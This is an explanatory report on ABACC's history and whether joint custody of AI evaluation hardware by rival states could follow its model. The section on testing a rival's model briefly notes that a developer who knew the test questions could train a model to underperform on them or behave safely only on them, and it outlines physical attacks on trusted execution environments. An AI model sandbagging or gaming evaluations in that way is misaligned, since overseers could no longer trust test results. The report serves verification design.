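# The Argentine–Brazilian nuclear inspection agency ABACC as a model for rival states jointly holding AI evaluation hardware

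## What ABACC is and what joint custody would mean

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies peaceful nuclear use worldwide, also checks both countries, partly in joint inspections with ABACC. The two governments created ABACC by treaty in July 1991, after a long rivalry in which both pursued advanced nuclear programmes. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes it as the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency.

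ABACC is a small agency that monitors a large amount of nuclear material. For 2025, it lists 98 inspectors, 119 inspections and 75 facilities holding 4,780 "significant quantities" of material. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, though the count includes material, such as natural uranium, that would first need a lot of processing.

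Two states that wanted to test each other's artificial intelligence (AI) models would face a related problem, because they would need computers that neither could use against the other. Whether an agency like ABACC could look after those computers depends first on what ABACC does with uranium.

### Why peaceful plants need checking

A nuclear power programme uses some of the same machinery as a weapons programme. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. To enrich uranium, a plant converts it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds the gas into centrifuges that raise the share of uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Georgia Tech says that energy programmes use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%.

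Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes before it reaches 5%. If losses are ignored, a kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in roughly 140 kilograms of natural uranium, in 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%, and in about 1.1 kilograms enriched to 90%. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed about 120 of the 139 kilograms of uranium-238 that a bomb-maker would want removed. An enrichment programme can then go further. In April 2021, IAEA inspectors verified that Iran was feeding uranium into centrifuges designed to enrich it from 5% to 60%. Argentina and Brazil both enrich uranium, and at the end of 2024 Argentina had two enrichment facilities and Brazil had three.

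Reprocessing can yield the other bomb material, plutonium. A reprocessing plant recovers usable uranium from spent reactor fuel, which also reduces the waste. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that certain forms of reprocessing separate out plutonium as well.

A neighbour who looks at such a plant from outside therefore learns little about its purpose. States have settled on safeguards to address this problem. These are technical measures that check whether a state has diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* presents them as a yearly cycle in which the agency collects information about a state, works out how to check that state, carries out the checks and draws a conclusion. Inspectors can detect diversion but cannot physically prevent it. However, a government that expects them to notice missing uranium has a reason not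 to divert it.

The basic measure is material accountancy, and Nuclear Engineering International describes containment and surveillance as an important complement to it. The IAEA likens accountancy to a bank audit. Inspectors check the plant's books against what the state has reported, then confirm that the material is there. To do this, they count and weigh items, scan them with radiation detectors, and send small samples to a laboratory, where analysts destroy the samples to measure them precisely.

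An audit of this kind describes the stock on the day of the visit, while containment and surveillance cover the time between visits. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras so that on their next visit they can tell whether anyone has opened or moved anything. If the seal on a store of spent fuel is intact and the camera footage shows nothing unusual, the earlier measurement is still valid. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". ABACC works in the same way, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 1,265 seals applied in 2024.

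Both methods start from what a state has declared, so they can miss undeclared material and activities. In 1991 the discovery of a secret weapons effort in Iraq, part of it hidden inside the declared programme, showed how poorly the IAEA's system could detect them. The IAEA has since added tools such as satellite images and swipe samples of dust, which can carry traces of undeclared work.

### Testing a rival's AI model

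A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. To evaluate a model, a tester runs it on a set of tasks and records what it does. Evaluation hardware is the computers used to run the model during these tests.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on treaty verification, mentions two reasons governments might want such tests of each other's models. They could confirm that AI capabilities are advancing slowly, or establish that a model has some particular quality. The main difficulties it names are making sure the testers have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making sure the tests measure what they claim to measure. Because the science of evaluation is young, the last difficulty may make testing useless for many properties, however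 good the hardware is.

Custody of the hardware affects both sides' security. Suppose one state wants to test a model that another owns. If the tester uses its own computers, the owner has to send its weights to a rival and can never be sure of getting every copy back. If the owner uses its own computers, the tester sees only the output, which might come from a less dangerous model or have been altered. The tester also needs to keep its test questions secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for secure devices attached to AI chips, explains that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to underperform on those specific tasks, or to behave safely only on them.

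Moving the machine to an agreed building does not remove the problem, because the building is still on some state's territory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes what the host state can do. It can limit which people and equipment reach the site, and it can monitor the signals that come out. The other state's guards might control the building, as they do at an embassy, but the host can still take it by force. A site at home reassures the host that nobody is stealing its data or interfering with its computations. The other state has the same worry about the host, and both may be justified, because the model and the tests can each be valuable secrets.

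A partial remedy is the trusted execution environment, an area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's operator. It encrypts its memory contents with keys that the operator's software never receives. It also provides attestation, in which the chip signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and a remote party can trace the signature to the chip's manufacturer before trusting the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current AI systems protect a model's weights in the memory of the main processor and the AI chips, and on the links between them. Two states could agree on a testing program, and the model's owner could withhold the key to the weights until the signed measurement matched that program.

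*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used such features in a pilot of confidential evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The parties to that pilot were cooperating, however, so the result does not show that the method would withstand a state determined to break it.

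Sources differ on how far the protection reaches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes environments that shield data even from the hardware's owner, although it also lists attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or timing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's version, says the guarantees hold only if whoever physically hosts the machine does not carry out invasive attacks on it. It is safer to plan on the second account, in which the protection is a real barrier to an owner working through software but may not stop one who opens the case.

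The weakness arises because server chips have to encrypt very large memories quickly, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that their makers gave up some resistance to physical attack to achieve this. In the newer designs, identical data produce identical encrypted data, and an attacker who taps the connection between processor and memory can exploit the repetition. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that demonstrated attacks on that connection cost less than $1,000. It adds that an attestation report doesn't show who has physical access to the machine, so a dishonest host can produce a valid one. A cloud company would risk its business by attacking its customers' machines, but a state might well consider a rival's best model worth the attempt.

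Attestation relies on a signature that traces back to a chipmaker such as AMD or NVIDIA. Both are American, so a rival of the United States may not accept the signature as neutral. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties may be able to transfer the authority to approve software from the chipmaker to a verifier they choose. That would help with software approval, but someone would still have to guard the hardware.

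### Inspection, custody and joint operation

"Joint control" of a sensitive object can mean quite different jobs. One is inspection, in which an inspector visits a site that someone else runs, checks an agreed fact and leaves. When an Argentine inspector takes samples at the enrichment plant in Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian operator remains in charge of the centrifuges. The inspector needs access and instruments she can trust, but not control of the plant.

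Custody is continuous physical control of an object, including the power to decide who may approach, open or move it. Harack and colleagues propose something of this kind in their "neutral mutually verified data center", which a third state or an international institution would control and both rivals would verify and monitor. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both rivals agreed. Harack and colleagues would prefer a location in a country not strongly aligned with either side, and they expect that each rival might keep the right to wipe or even destroy the machines on its own if it feared an attack. They think construction could plausibly start at once, but they also say that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution and that the idea might prove infeasible.

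In a joint operation, staff from both sides run the equipment together. Harack and colleagues also suggest, for example, a "hardware verification facility" to which both states would bring devices and where their engineers would examine them side by side. Taking turns would usually not work, because if one state tested a device alone in a closed laboratory, the other could reasonably fear that the device had been altered, and whoever went last would always be under suspicion. Harack and colleagues allow an exception where tests are quick and cheap and would reveal any tampering. The two sides could then keep swapping the device in a random order, so that neither knew whether it would have the last turn.

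ABACC carries out inspections, but it does not hold Argentina's and Brazil's uranium or run their plants. Using it as a model for joint custody or operation of AI evaluation hardware would therefore go beyond what it does now. That extension needs an argument, and no published proposal appears to have made one. Harack and colleagues leave open whether an international institution is desirable for AI verification at all.

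ABACC's existing work provides some basis for joint custody. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentine and Brazilian plants at the time of its 2024 report, so each country already tolerates equipment on its soil that belongs to an agency half run by the other. Between April and September 2024, ABACC also kept inspectors almost continuously at the Angra 2 power station in Brazil while the operator moved spent fuel into dry storage. That is closer to standing guard than an ordinary inspection is. Even so, the material remained in the operator's hands, and inspectors can learn of interference from a seal or camera only after it has happened. A late discovery may still be useful with uranium, but it can't recover model weights that have been copied.

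Joint custody would also require far more staff than ABACC's inspections do. Posting one guard from each state around the clock, in three eight-hour shifts, would take about 2,200 person-days a year at a single site. ABACC's inspections across all the facilities of both countries took 543 inspector-days in 2024.

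## The political conditions for mutual inspection

Argentina was showing Brazilian visitors round one of its nuclear power stations nearly two decades before ABACC's first inspections. The two countries had competed for leadership in South America since independence but had fought only one war, in the 1820s. The Argentine ambassador Julio Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, attributes their nuclear rivalry more to a wish to keep up with each other than to fear of attack. For example, both claimed the seat on the IAEA's governing board that the agency's statute reserves for the most advanced nuclear country in their region. The IAEA couldn't decide between them, so they took turns.

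Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they considered discriminatory because it lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and obliges all other members to do without them and accept inspection. They also refused to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, fully into force on their territory. By the 1980s, each had plants that no outsider inspected.

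### From the first visits to the presidents' visits

In 1973 a Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, visited the Atucha nuclear power station near Buenos Aires. A delegation from Brazil's War College followed in 1974, a few weeks after India tested a nuclear explosive. Atucha's director, Jorge Cosentino, received both and argued that the two countries should work together. Argentina had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium and Brazil had chosen ones that need enriched uranium, so each could learn from the other. He thought cooperation would also answer foreign accusations that one of them wanted a bomb.

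The visits gave engineers personal contacts and an argument to take to their governments, but the engineers could not settle the matter themselves. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history based on Argentine, Brazilian and German archives, Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits of cooperation in a memorandum to President Geisel, who wrote on it that the two countries would first have to resolve "pending issues", including Itaipu.

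The idea of mutual inspection was available fourteen years before the treaty that created ABACC, but Argentina and Brazil lacked a political reason to adopt it. They were in dispute over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned on the Paraná River. Argentina wanted to build its own dam with Paraguay downstream, at Corpus, and feared that Itaipu would leave too little water for Corpus. While this dispute lasted, outsiders proposed inspection plans. In 1974 West German diplomats, whose country hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors, suggested a South American inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, the European body that inspects nuclear plants in its member states. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazilian officials dismissed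 it as the initiative of a private individual.

On 19 October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels and limits that allowed both dams to go ahead, which removed the obstacle Geisel had named. Military governments ruled both Argentina and Brazil at the time, and Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, stresses that it was the military on both sides who decided to make the deal. Seven months later Brazil's President Figueiredo went to Buenos Aires, the first visit by a Brazilian president in more than four decades, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Argentina's President Videla.

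The 1980 agreement covered joint research on power reactors, exchanges of nuclear material, the search for uranium and the manufacture of reactor fuel. Neither country gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, but the agreement gave their national nuclear commissions an official reason to work together. Dunlap reports that informal meetings between the commissions' experts followed.

In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), then lost them in a war with the United Kingdom. Brazil was officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in the United Kingdom, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. Argentina and Brazil then revised their military doctrines to pay more attention to threats from outside the continent. Spektor found that by 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped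 teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. Carasales gives the war less credit, saying it diverted attention from relations between the two countries. Both accounts could be right, since the war may have delayed the nuclear talks while giving Argentine officers less reason to fear Brazil.

The defeat also helped bring down Argentina's military government. Raúl Alfonsín took office as an elected president in December 1983, and José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades in March 1985. Carasales thinks civilian rule made nuclear decisions easier, because the new governments had more authority over their armed forces. But the two countries had begun talking under military rule. In 1983 Argentina's military government told Brazil, before it told the public, that Argentina could enrich uranium. The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce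 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* describes a continuing dialogue on sensitive nuclear questions between 1983 and 1985, while the military still governed Brazil. "Peaceful nuclear explosions" were those used for purposes such as excavation. A promise to renounce them mattered because the device is technically the same as a bomb.

In May 1985 Alfonsín's government suggested that Argentina and Brazil negotiate a system for checking each other's nuclear activities. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, which reproduces documents from the period, says Argentina wanted to reassure both sides that neither was about to build a nuclear explosive, protect each side's industrial secrets, and bring the two nuclear industries closer together.

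Relations worsened before the presidents could meet. The Brazilian press quoted the army minister as favouring a bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked to see the foreign minister about it. On 10 October 1985 a Brazilian Air Force plane left its planned route and flew twice over Pilcaniyeu, where Argentina had secretly built an enrichment plant.

Alfonsín and Sarney met in Foz do Iguaçu, Brazil, in November 1985. Argentina proposed mutual safeguards, but Brazil would agree only to a joint working group on nuclear policy. The Iguaçu declaration still gave the two governments a regular place to discuss nuclear matters. Carasales also considers it important that the group was run by the foreign ministries, which were keener on progress than the nuclear commissions or the armed forces.

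In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts, apparently dug for a nuclear test, at Serra do Cachimbo, an air base in the Amazon. The Brazilian government denied this until 1990. Argentina knew about the site but decided not to let it stop the talks, an attitude that Spektor's interviewees called "strategic patience". Alfonsín instead offered to open the plant that the Brazilian plane had flown over.

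Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. No international inspectors had access to the plant, and Argentina had never opened it to the public. Sarney returned the gesture in September by sending an envoy to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín, before the public announcement, that Brazil too could enrich uranium. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo, and in November the two presidents visited Argentina's reprocessing laboratories at Ezeiza.

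The presidential visits could not establish how much uranium a plant had made or where it had gone, but they showed each government that the other's president could open a secret plant even when some officers objected. At Iperó the presidents also turned the working group into a standing committee that met every 120 days, alternately in each country. The committee later wrote the rules for mutual inspection.

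### The declaration of 28 November 1990

Alfonsín left office in 1989 and Sarney in 1990. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, came from rival parties but sped up work on the nuclear understandings, which some observers had feared they would drop. In September 1990 Collor threw a spadeful of lime into one of the shafts at Cachimbo to mark its closure, and then renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations.

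On 28 November Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu and issued a declaration on a common nuclear policy. Burns (1990) circulated an English translation, *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, within the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a few days later. The presidents approved the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC), the shared rules that the standing committee had drafted, and applied it to all nuclear activities in both countries.

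They then set a first stage to be finished within 45 days, by 12 January 1991. The two countries would exchange descriptive lists of all their nuclear facilities, declare their initial stocks of nuclear material to each other, and carry out first inspections of each other's central records. They would also present their system of records and reports to the IAEA, so that it would fit with the reports they already sent there about plants under existing safeguards agreements.

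The tasks begin with paperwork. A list of facilities shows the other side where nuclear material may be, and a declared stock gives it a figure to check. Inspecting the central records then shows whether a country keeps accounts that could support its declaration. Neither country had to let foreigners into an enrichment hall, where the commercial and military secrets were, to complete these tasks. If one side had failed to deliver its lists, the other would have found out within weeks, having revealed relatively little.

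After this stage, the two governments would negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which became the Quadripartite Agreement of December 1991, and work to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force. The English and Spanish texts differ on the order of these steps. In the English text, the governments would act on Tlatelolco "pending" the IAEA agreement, while in the Spanish they would act once it was concluded. Carasales describes the Spanish order, which events also followed, since both countries completed their accession to the treaty only in 1994.

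Carasales also writes that the declaration created ABACC, but its text doesn't mention any agency. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, recalled Menem and Collor saying at Foz do Iguaçu that they wanted an organisation to run the common system. This surprised the experts who had drafted the system, because they had expected the two national commissions to inspect each other directly. The presidents may therefore have announced the idea at the meeting without writing it into the declaration. The treaty of July 1991 gave ABACC its legal basis.

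### Whether inspection created the trust

Historians and former officials disagree about how much inspection contributed to the reconciliation. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to copy ABACC, because two hostile states could begin with inspection if it produces trust, but would first have to build trust in other ways if it only secures trust that already exists.

*Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999) gives inspection a large role. It summarises an October 1998 workshop where officials and scholars from Argentina, Brazil and the United States reviewed the history. Several participants considered confidence-building in the nuclear field essential, and Doyle writes that mutual inspections "eventually broke down suspicions" about the two programmes.

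Doyle's examples, however, are the exchanges of 1986 to 1988, such as Argentine officials' tour of a Brazilian naval research laboratory in December 1986. Carasales insists that these were visits, pointing out that until 1989 no document the two governments signed contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding", although "confidence" appeared repeatedly. Unlike an inspector, who compares the material in a plant with the accounts, a visitor sees what the host decides to show. Doyle's evidence therefore supports the view that access helped to build trust, but it can't show what inspection did, because formal inspection had not begun.

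Others think ABACC consolidated a friendship the two countries had already made. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* takes this position, tracing the friendship to the dam settlement, the war of 1982 and the return to democracy. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) goes further. Its organisers questioned former officials from both countries over three days, with declassified documents in front of them, and concluded that the two had been political rivals but never nuclear rivals. They gave much of the credit to personal relationships between scientists and officials. Many of the scientists had trained together in Europe or the United States, and according to Spektor, none of them seriously thought the other country was about to build a weapon.

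Argentina's reaction to the Cachimbo shafts is probably the best evidence for this view. After the suspected test site came to light, Argentina invited Brazil's president to its enrichment plant. A government that truly feared a Brazilian bomb would have had good reason to break off talks or speed up its own programme.

The stronger claim warrants caution, though. Spektor helped run the workshop, so his paper and the University of Birmingham's summary do not count as independent findings. People who built a successful partnership may also remember less fear than they felt. Some of the documents are evidence against the claim, including those on the flights over Pilcaniyeu and the Argentine ambassador's alarm about the army minister. Spektor describes an older school of historians who saw a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. In their account,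 Argentina made peace because it was falling behind Brazil and wanted to tie its neighbour to commitments while it still could.

Spektor concludes that the nuclear institutions have managed mistrust between the two countries without removing it. According to a leaked US embassy cable from 2009, Argentine officials thought that if Brazil ever left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapon, Argentina might respond by building an advanced but peaceful piece of nuclear technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, to show what it was capable of. This suggests that ABACC was still needed eighteen years after its creation. Carasales had already written in 1995 that the confidence gained from visits is temporary and that states need controls to make it last.

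Another explanation for the cooperation is pressure from outside the region. After India's 1974 nuclear test, nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. US President Jimmy Carter pressed West Germany to withhold sensitive technology from Brazil, and Argentina was in a dispute with Washington over a reactor and a heavy water plant. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that both governments considered the US refusal of technology more threatening than each other's nuclear programmes. Spektor describes the cooperation that followed as a shared shield against demands that the two countries join the NPT.

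The documents support well the explanation that Argentina and Brazil cooperated to reassure other countries. Cosentino was already arguing in 1974 that cooperation would have this effect. When Argentina proposed mutual controls in May 1985, it wanted to reassure other countries enough that it could stay out of a treaty it considered unfair. Carasales says that reassuring other countries was not the determining aim in the 1980s and that neither government publicly named it as a motive. The two foreign ministries' internal papers suggest that this aim mattered more than he allows.

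Outside pressure also explains the timing of formal inspection. By 1990, Carasales writes, both governments could see that the visits and declarations had not ended foreign suspicions, and that other countries wanted verification tied to the international system. Several people at Doyle's workshop thought that a conference in Montevideo in October 1989 had helped make this clear. Foreign governments also restricted the supply of nuclear technology. In the early 1980s, US diplomacy kept key components from the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, which Argentina never completed. In the late 1980s, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom began to demand IAEA safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants.

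It is harder to say whether the restrictions did more good than harm. Stimson Center research found that they made both programmes slower and more expensive, but also strengthened the nationalist belief that advanced countries were victimising Argentina and Brazil. The prospect of foreign investment and better technology helped domestic supporters of a policy change. Some participants in Doyle's workshop suspected that export controls had made the two countries less likely to join the international system. Both still joined the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

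Each explanation fits a different part of the history. The dam settlement and a shared resentment of the suppliers best explain why the two countries began to cooperate around 1980. The visits and the civilian presidents explain much of the confidence they had gained in each other by 1988. Outside pressure is the most convincing reason they added formal inspection in 1990, since by then they trusted each other more and might otherwise have been content with visits. Inspection then let each country keep checking after the presidents who had toured the plants had left office. ABACC is therefore good evidence that inspection can preserve trust between rivals, but only weak evidence that it can create trust.

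### Whether other rivals could copy ABACC

In December 2014, Dunlap asked two ABACC directors whether the agency's model could work elsewhere. Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, who jointly ran planning and evaluation, described three conditions that had made the agency possible.

- **Technical alignment.** Each country had its own system of nuclear accounts, and experts had to make the two compatible.
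- **Political and military confidence.** The governments and armed forces had to stop treating each other as likely enemies.
- **Willingness to accept an inspectorate.** Both states had to submit to an agency with stricter demands than a promise not to build weapons.

The technical work came before the political decision to create ABACC. From the mid-1980s a joint group met every month, alternating between the two countries, to work out a common system. Peixoto said the governments could make that decision only once the system was in place. US laboratories, including Los Alamos, had made the task easier by training safeguards experts from both countries. Participants in Doyle's workshop said this training gave them a common technical language. Marzo recalled that the negotiators already knew each other from a training course.

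Willingness to accept inspectors seems to be the rarest of the three. Both directors thought that most countries would much rather join a nuclear-weapon-free zone, in which states promise to keep such weapons out of their region, than accept rigorous inspections. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones, while ABACC has two members.

The directors disagreed about whether a similar system could work in other regions. Peixoto admitted that it would be difficult to build between countries with less confidence in each other or with a different weapons status, but thought parts of ABACC's system could work even in the Middle East. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful. In her account, trust began among engineers and technicians and only later reached the political leaders, and she did not expect this to happen in the same way elsewhere. They may have disagreed partly because two hostile states could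 adopt ABACC's accounting methods without much trust but could not reproduce the relationships among the people who use them.

The two Koreas meet few of the conditions. North Korea has nuclear weapons and South Korea does not, so they could not accept equal obligations unless the North first gave up its arsenal. ABACC has had a technical cooperation agreement with South Korea's safeguards institute since 2006, but it involves only the South. In 2022, Dunlap saw no sign that North Korea wanted an arrangement like ABACC.

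The Middle East has a similar imbalance, because Israel is the only state there with nuclear weapons. Interest in the South American example dates back to at least the 1990s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Argentina and Brazil* (1997) contains transcripts of seminars the institute sponsored on the subject in Israel in 1996 and Egypt in 1997. The region could still conceivably adopt parts of the system, as Peixoto hoped, for example a shared format for nuclear accounts. But political confidence is missing, and Israel would have to decide what to do about its weapons before it could accept the rule that ABACC enforces.

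India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so they are at least in comparable positions. Dunlap suggests that, perhaps surprisingly, an agency like ABACC might have a better chance between them. He thinks technical cooperation is plausible and that their almost 25 years of coexistence as nuclear-armed neighbours are a form of confidence-building. In his view, the biggest obstacle is finding the will on both sides to accept a strict inspection schedule.

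This assessment is probably too generous on the second condition. India and Pakistan may have avoided a major war because each fears the other's weapons, which is different from believing that the other has peaceful intentions. Their agency would also need a different task from ABACC's, because both countries already use nuclear material in weapons. Inspectors might instead check that civilian plants stay civilian, or that neither side exceeds an agreed limit.

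In 1995 Carasales raised the more general objection that two states were highly unlikely to build confidence in the nuclear field while almost everything else pushed them towards conflict. Argentina and Brazil had been competitors but never enemies, and their nuclear agreements were part of a much wider reconciliation that included trade and economic integration. Most participants in Doyle's workshop also doubted that the lessons would apply elsewhere, partly because countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger motives to acquire nuclear weapons.

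### The United States and China

The United States and China lack the imbalance that rules out Korea, since both have nuclear weapons and both have companies that build advanced AI models. Carasales thought a roughly equal level of development had helped Argentina and Brazil cooperate, because neither was asking the other to accept permanent inferiority. In other respects, the United States and China are far from meeting the conditions Peixoto and Fernández Moreno described.

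Technical alignment would require both sides to agree on how to test a model and record the result. Argentina and Brazil could build on decades of international practice in weighing and measuring uranium, but AI testers have no accepted unit comparable to a significant quantity of nuclear material. If the order in which Argentina and Brazil proceeded is a guide, American and Chinese specialists would have to agree on the tests before their governments could usefully create an agency to run them. They could start without access to anyone's secret models by running the same tests on public ones.

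Political confidence is the hardest condition to meet. The United States and China are each other's main military rivals and disagree about the future of Taiwan. Argentine and Brazilian officers also planned for a possible war with each other, as Spektor notes, but neither country faced an imminent threat from the other. Geisel's note of 1974 shows how a quarrel about something else can block technical cooperation that specialists on both sides want. Doyle concludes that governments should keep such talks separate from their other disputes as far as they can. Carasales would reply that they can do so only to a limited extent. The history partly supports both views, since Argentine and Brazilian engineers stayed in touch throughout the dispute over Itaipu, but formal agreement came after it was settled.

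The United States and China would also need a different reason to accept inspectors. Argentina and Brazil shared a grievance against foreign suppliers, and by 1990 they could expect better access to technology in return for inspection. No outside power can put similar pressure on both the United States and China. In one of their main disputes, the United States is itself the supplier, and it has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It could in principle offer to relax those restrictions in exchange for inspection, but China might see the offer much as Brazil saw Carter's policy, as a stronger country's attempt to control its development.

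The presidents of the United States and China held a summit in May 2026, and on 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, with a further exchange due by November. These talks resemble Argentina and Brazil's working group of 1985 more than their declaration of 1990. They give officials a place to meet but do not by themselves give either side the right to examine what the other has built.

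One view is that such talks should seek limits on AI that each government could verify. The other is that only talks about reducing risks are realistic, for instance on how to warn each other of an accident. Supporters of verified limits can point out that Argentina's request for mutual controls in May 1985 did no harm, even though Brazil was unwilling. Brazil countered with the working group, and six years later the two countries had a treaty.

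The first agreements between Argentina and Brazil offer some support for modest talks. One early protocol committed the two countries to inform and help each other immediately in a nuclear accident, and they signed it before the IAEA had similar conventions ready. It required no inspection and very little trust, since each country had an interest in hearing about radiation that might cross its border. Rival states could agree to report AI accidents to each other out of the same kind of interest.

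The South American sequence suggests that the United States and China could begin with accident warnings while a separate group of specialists works on verification methods. A design would then be ready if political relations improved, as the common system was when Menem and Collor met in 1990. Their 45-day stage also shows how a first exchange could be small. Each government might list the sites where it tests advanced models and let the other examine the central record of those tests, before either had to let a foreign inspector near a machine that holds model weights.

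## Setting up the agency: charter, staff and disputes

When Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990, Argentina and Brazil had agreed how to keep their nuclear accounts but had not decided who would check them. Diplomats and politicians had been proposing inspectorates for the two countries since 1974, and *"A verification cotton" between crystals* sorts their proposals into three types. The national nuclear commissions could inspect each other's plants, a regional organisation could inspect both countries, or the two states could create a joint agency.

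### The three forms

Mutual inspection was the simplest form because it needed no new institution. Under Paul Findley's 1977 plan, inspectors from each country would have visited the other's plants to supplement the IAEA's existing checks under separate agreements. Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) and Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) would each have kept control of its own country's nuclear accounts. Alfonsín's government also had mutual checks in mind in May 1985, but it wanted a system independent of the IAEA and still credible to it.

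In 1974, West German diplomats suggested a regional inspectorate called SUDATOM. They expected Argentina and Brazil to join first and other South American countries to follow, and they thought local inspectors would make checks cheaper. Their ambassador, Werner Ungerer, also imagined an international organisation that would manage enrichment and reprocessing plants in several parts of the world, including one in South America that would mainly supply Argentina and Brazil. This came closest to joint custody of all the early ideas, since an international body would have both run and inspected the plants. Brazil was not convinced, and in 1976 it accepted IAEA safeguards on everything built under its deal with West Germany.

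Argentina revived the name SUDATOM in 1986 for an organisation that other Latin American countries could join. Argentina hoped that inspections would also help both countries drop their reservations about the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Neither version settled whether CNEN and CNEA would continue alongside the regional body or merge into it, and the Argentine version left open whether inspections would be regular or occasional.

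Argentina and Brazil wanted more than inspections by their own nuclear commissions, but they hesitated to create an organisation like Euratom, which does not answer to national nuclear authorities. They therefore kept the commissions, placed a small agency, ABACC, between them and closed it to other countries. Excluding others probably made it easier to keep the two countries equal, because a third member could have sided with one against the other.

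Marco Marzo recalled that the negotiators dropped the experts' original plan for direct inspection by CNEN and CNEA when they realised that any anomaly could cause a conflict between the two countries.

If CNEA's inspectors had found less uranium at a Brazilian plant than its books showed, the finding would have come from a branch of the Argentine government. Brazil would have had to answer it as an Argentine accusation, even if a faulty scale had caused the discrepancy. CNEA also ran much of Argentina's own nuclear programme, so Brazilian officials might have suspected its motives. If an agency belonging to both countries made the same finding, Brazilians would hold half the posts in the office that examined it and could ask for a second weighing before any minister had to take a position.

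The negotiators also wanted an intermediary between the two countries and the rest of the world. Bernardino Campos, a safeguards expert and former Brazilian naval officer, compared the agency to cotton between two crystals, which are hard but break easily. He was thinking of Brazil's relations with international inspectors, whom many Brazilians suspected of industrial espionage.

### The treaty of July 1991

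Menem and Collor signed the Bilateral Agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, and it took effect on 12 December, after both congresses ratified it. The treaty is short, with 22 articles and an annex. Brazil's foreign ministry, the Ministério das Relações Exteriores, printed the full text in its *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (1991). The accompanying notes presented the treaty as part of an effort to reverse Brazil's bad reputation abroad over sensitive technology.

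In Article I, both countries promise to use the nuclear material and plants under their control only for peaceful purposes, and not to test, make, acquire or store nuclear weapons. The ban also covers every other nuclear explosive device as long as nobody can technically distinguish a peaceful one from a weapon. Article IV places all nuclear material, in all nuclear activities, under the SCCC.

Articles II and III preserve the two countries' rights to develop nuclear energy, protect their industrial, technological and commercial secrets, and use nuclear power to propel vehicles, including submarines. ABACC must check the promise in Article I within these limits. An agency that tested AI models would also need a promise to check. It would not be enough for countries to promise to let each other test their models, because that does not define what result would count as a violation.

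Article VI gives ABACC legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own cameras and appear in court under its own name. It may make agreements with other countries or organisations only if both governments expressly approve. It has two organs, a Commission that governs it and a Secretariat that carries out the work.

The Commission has four members, two from each country. In 2022, according to Dunlap, each country had one member from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority. The Commission appoints the professional staff, approves the budget and the inspection procedures, and supervises the Secretariat. It meets three times a year, so it cannot manage daily work.

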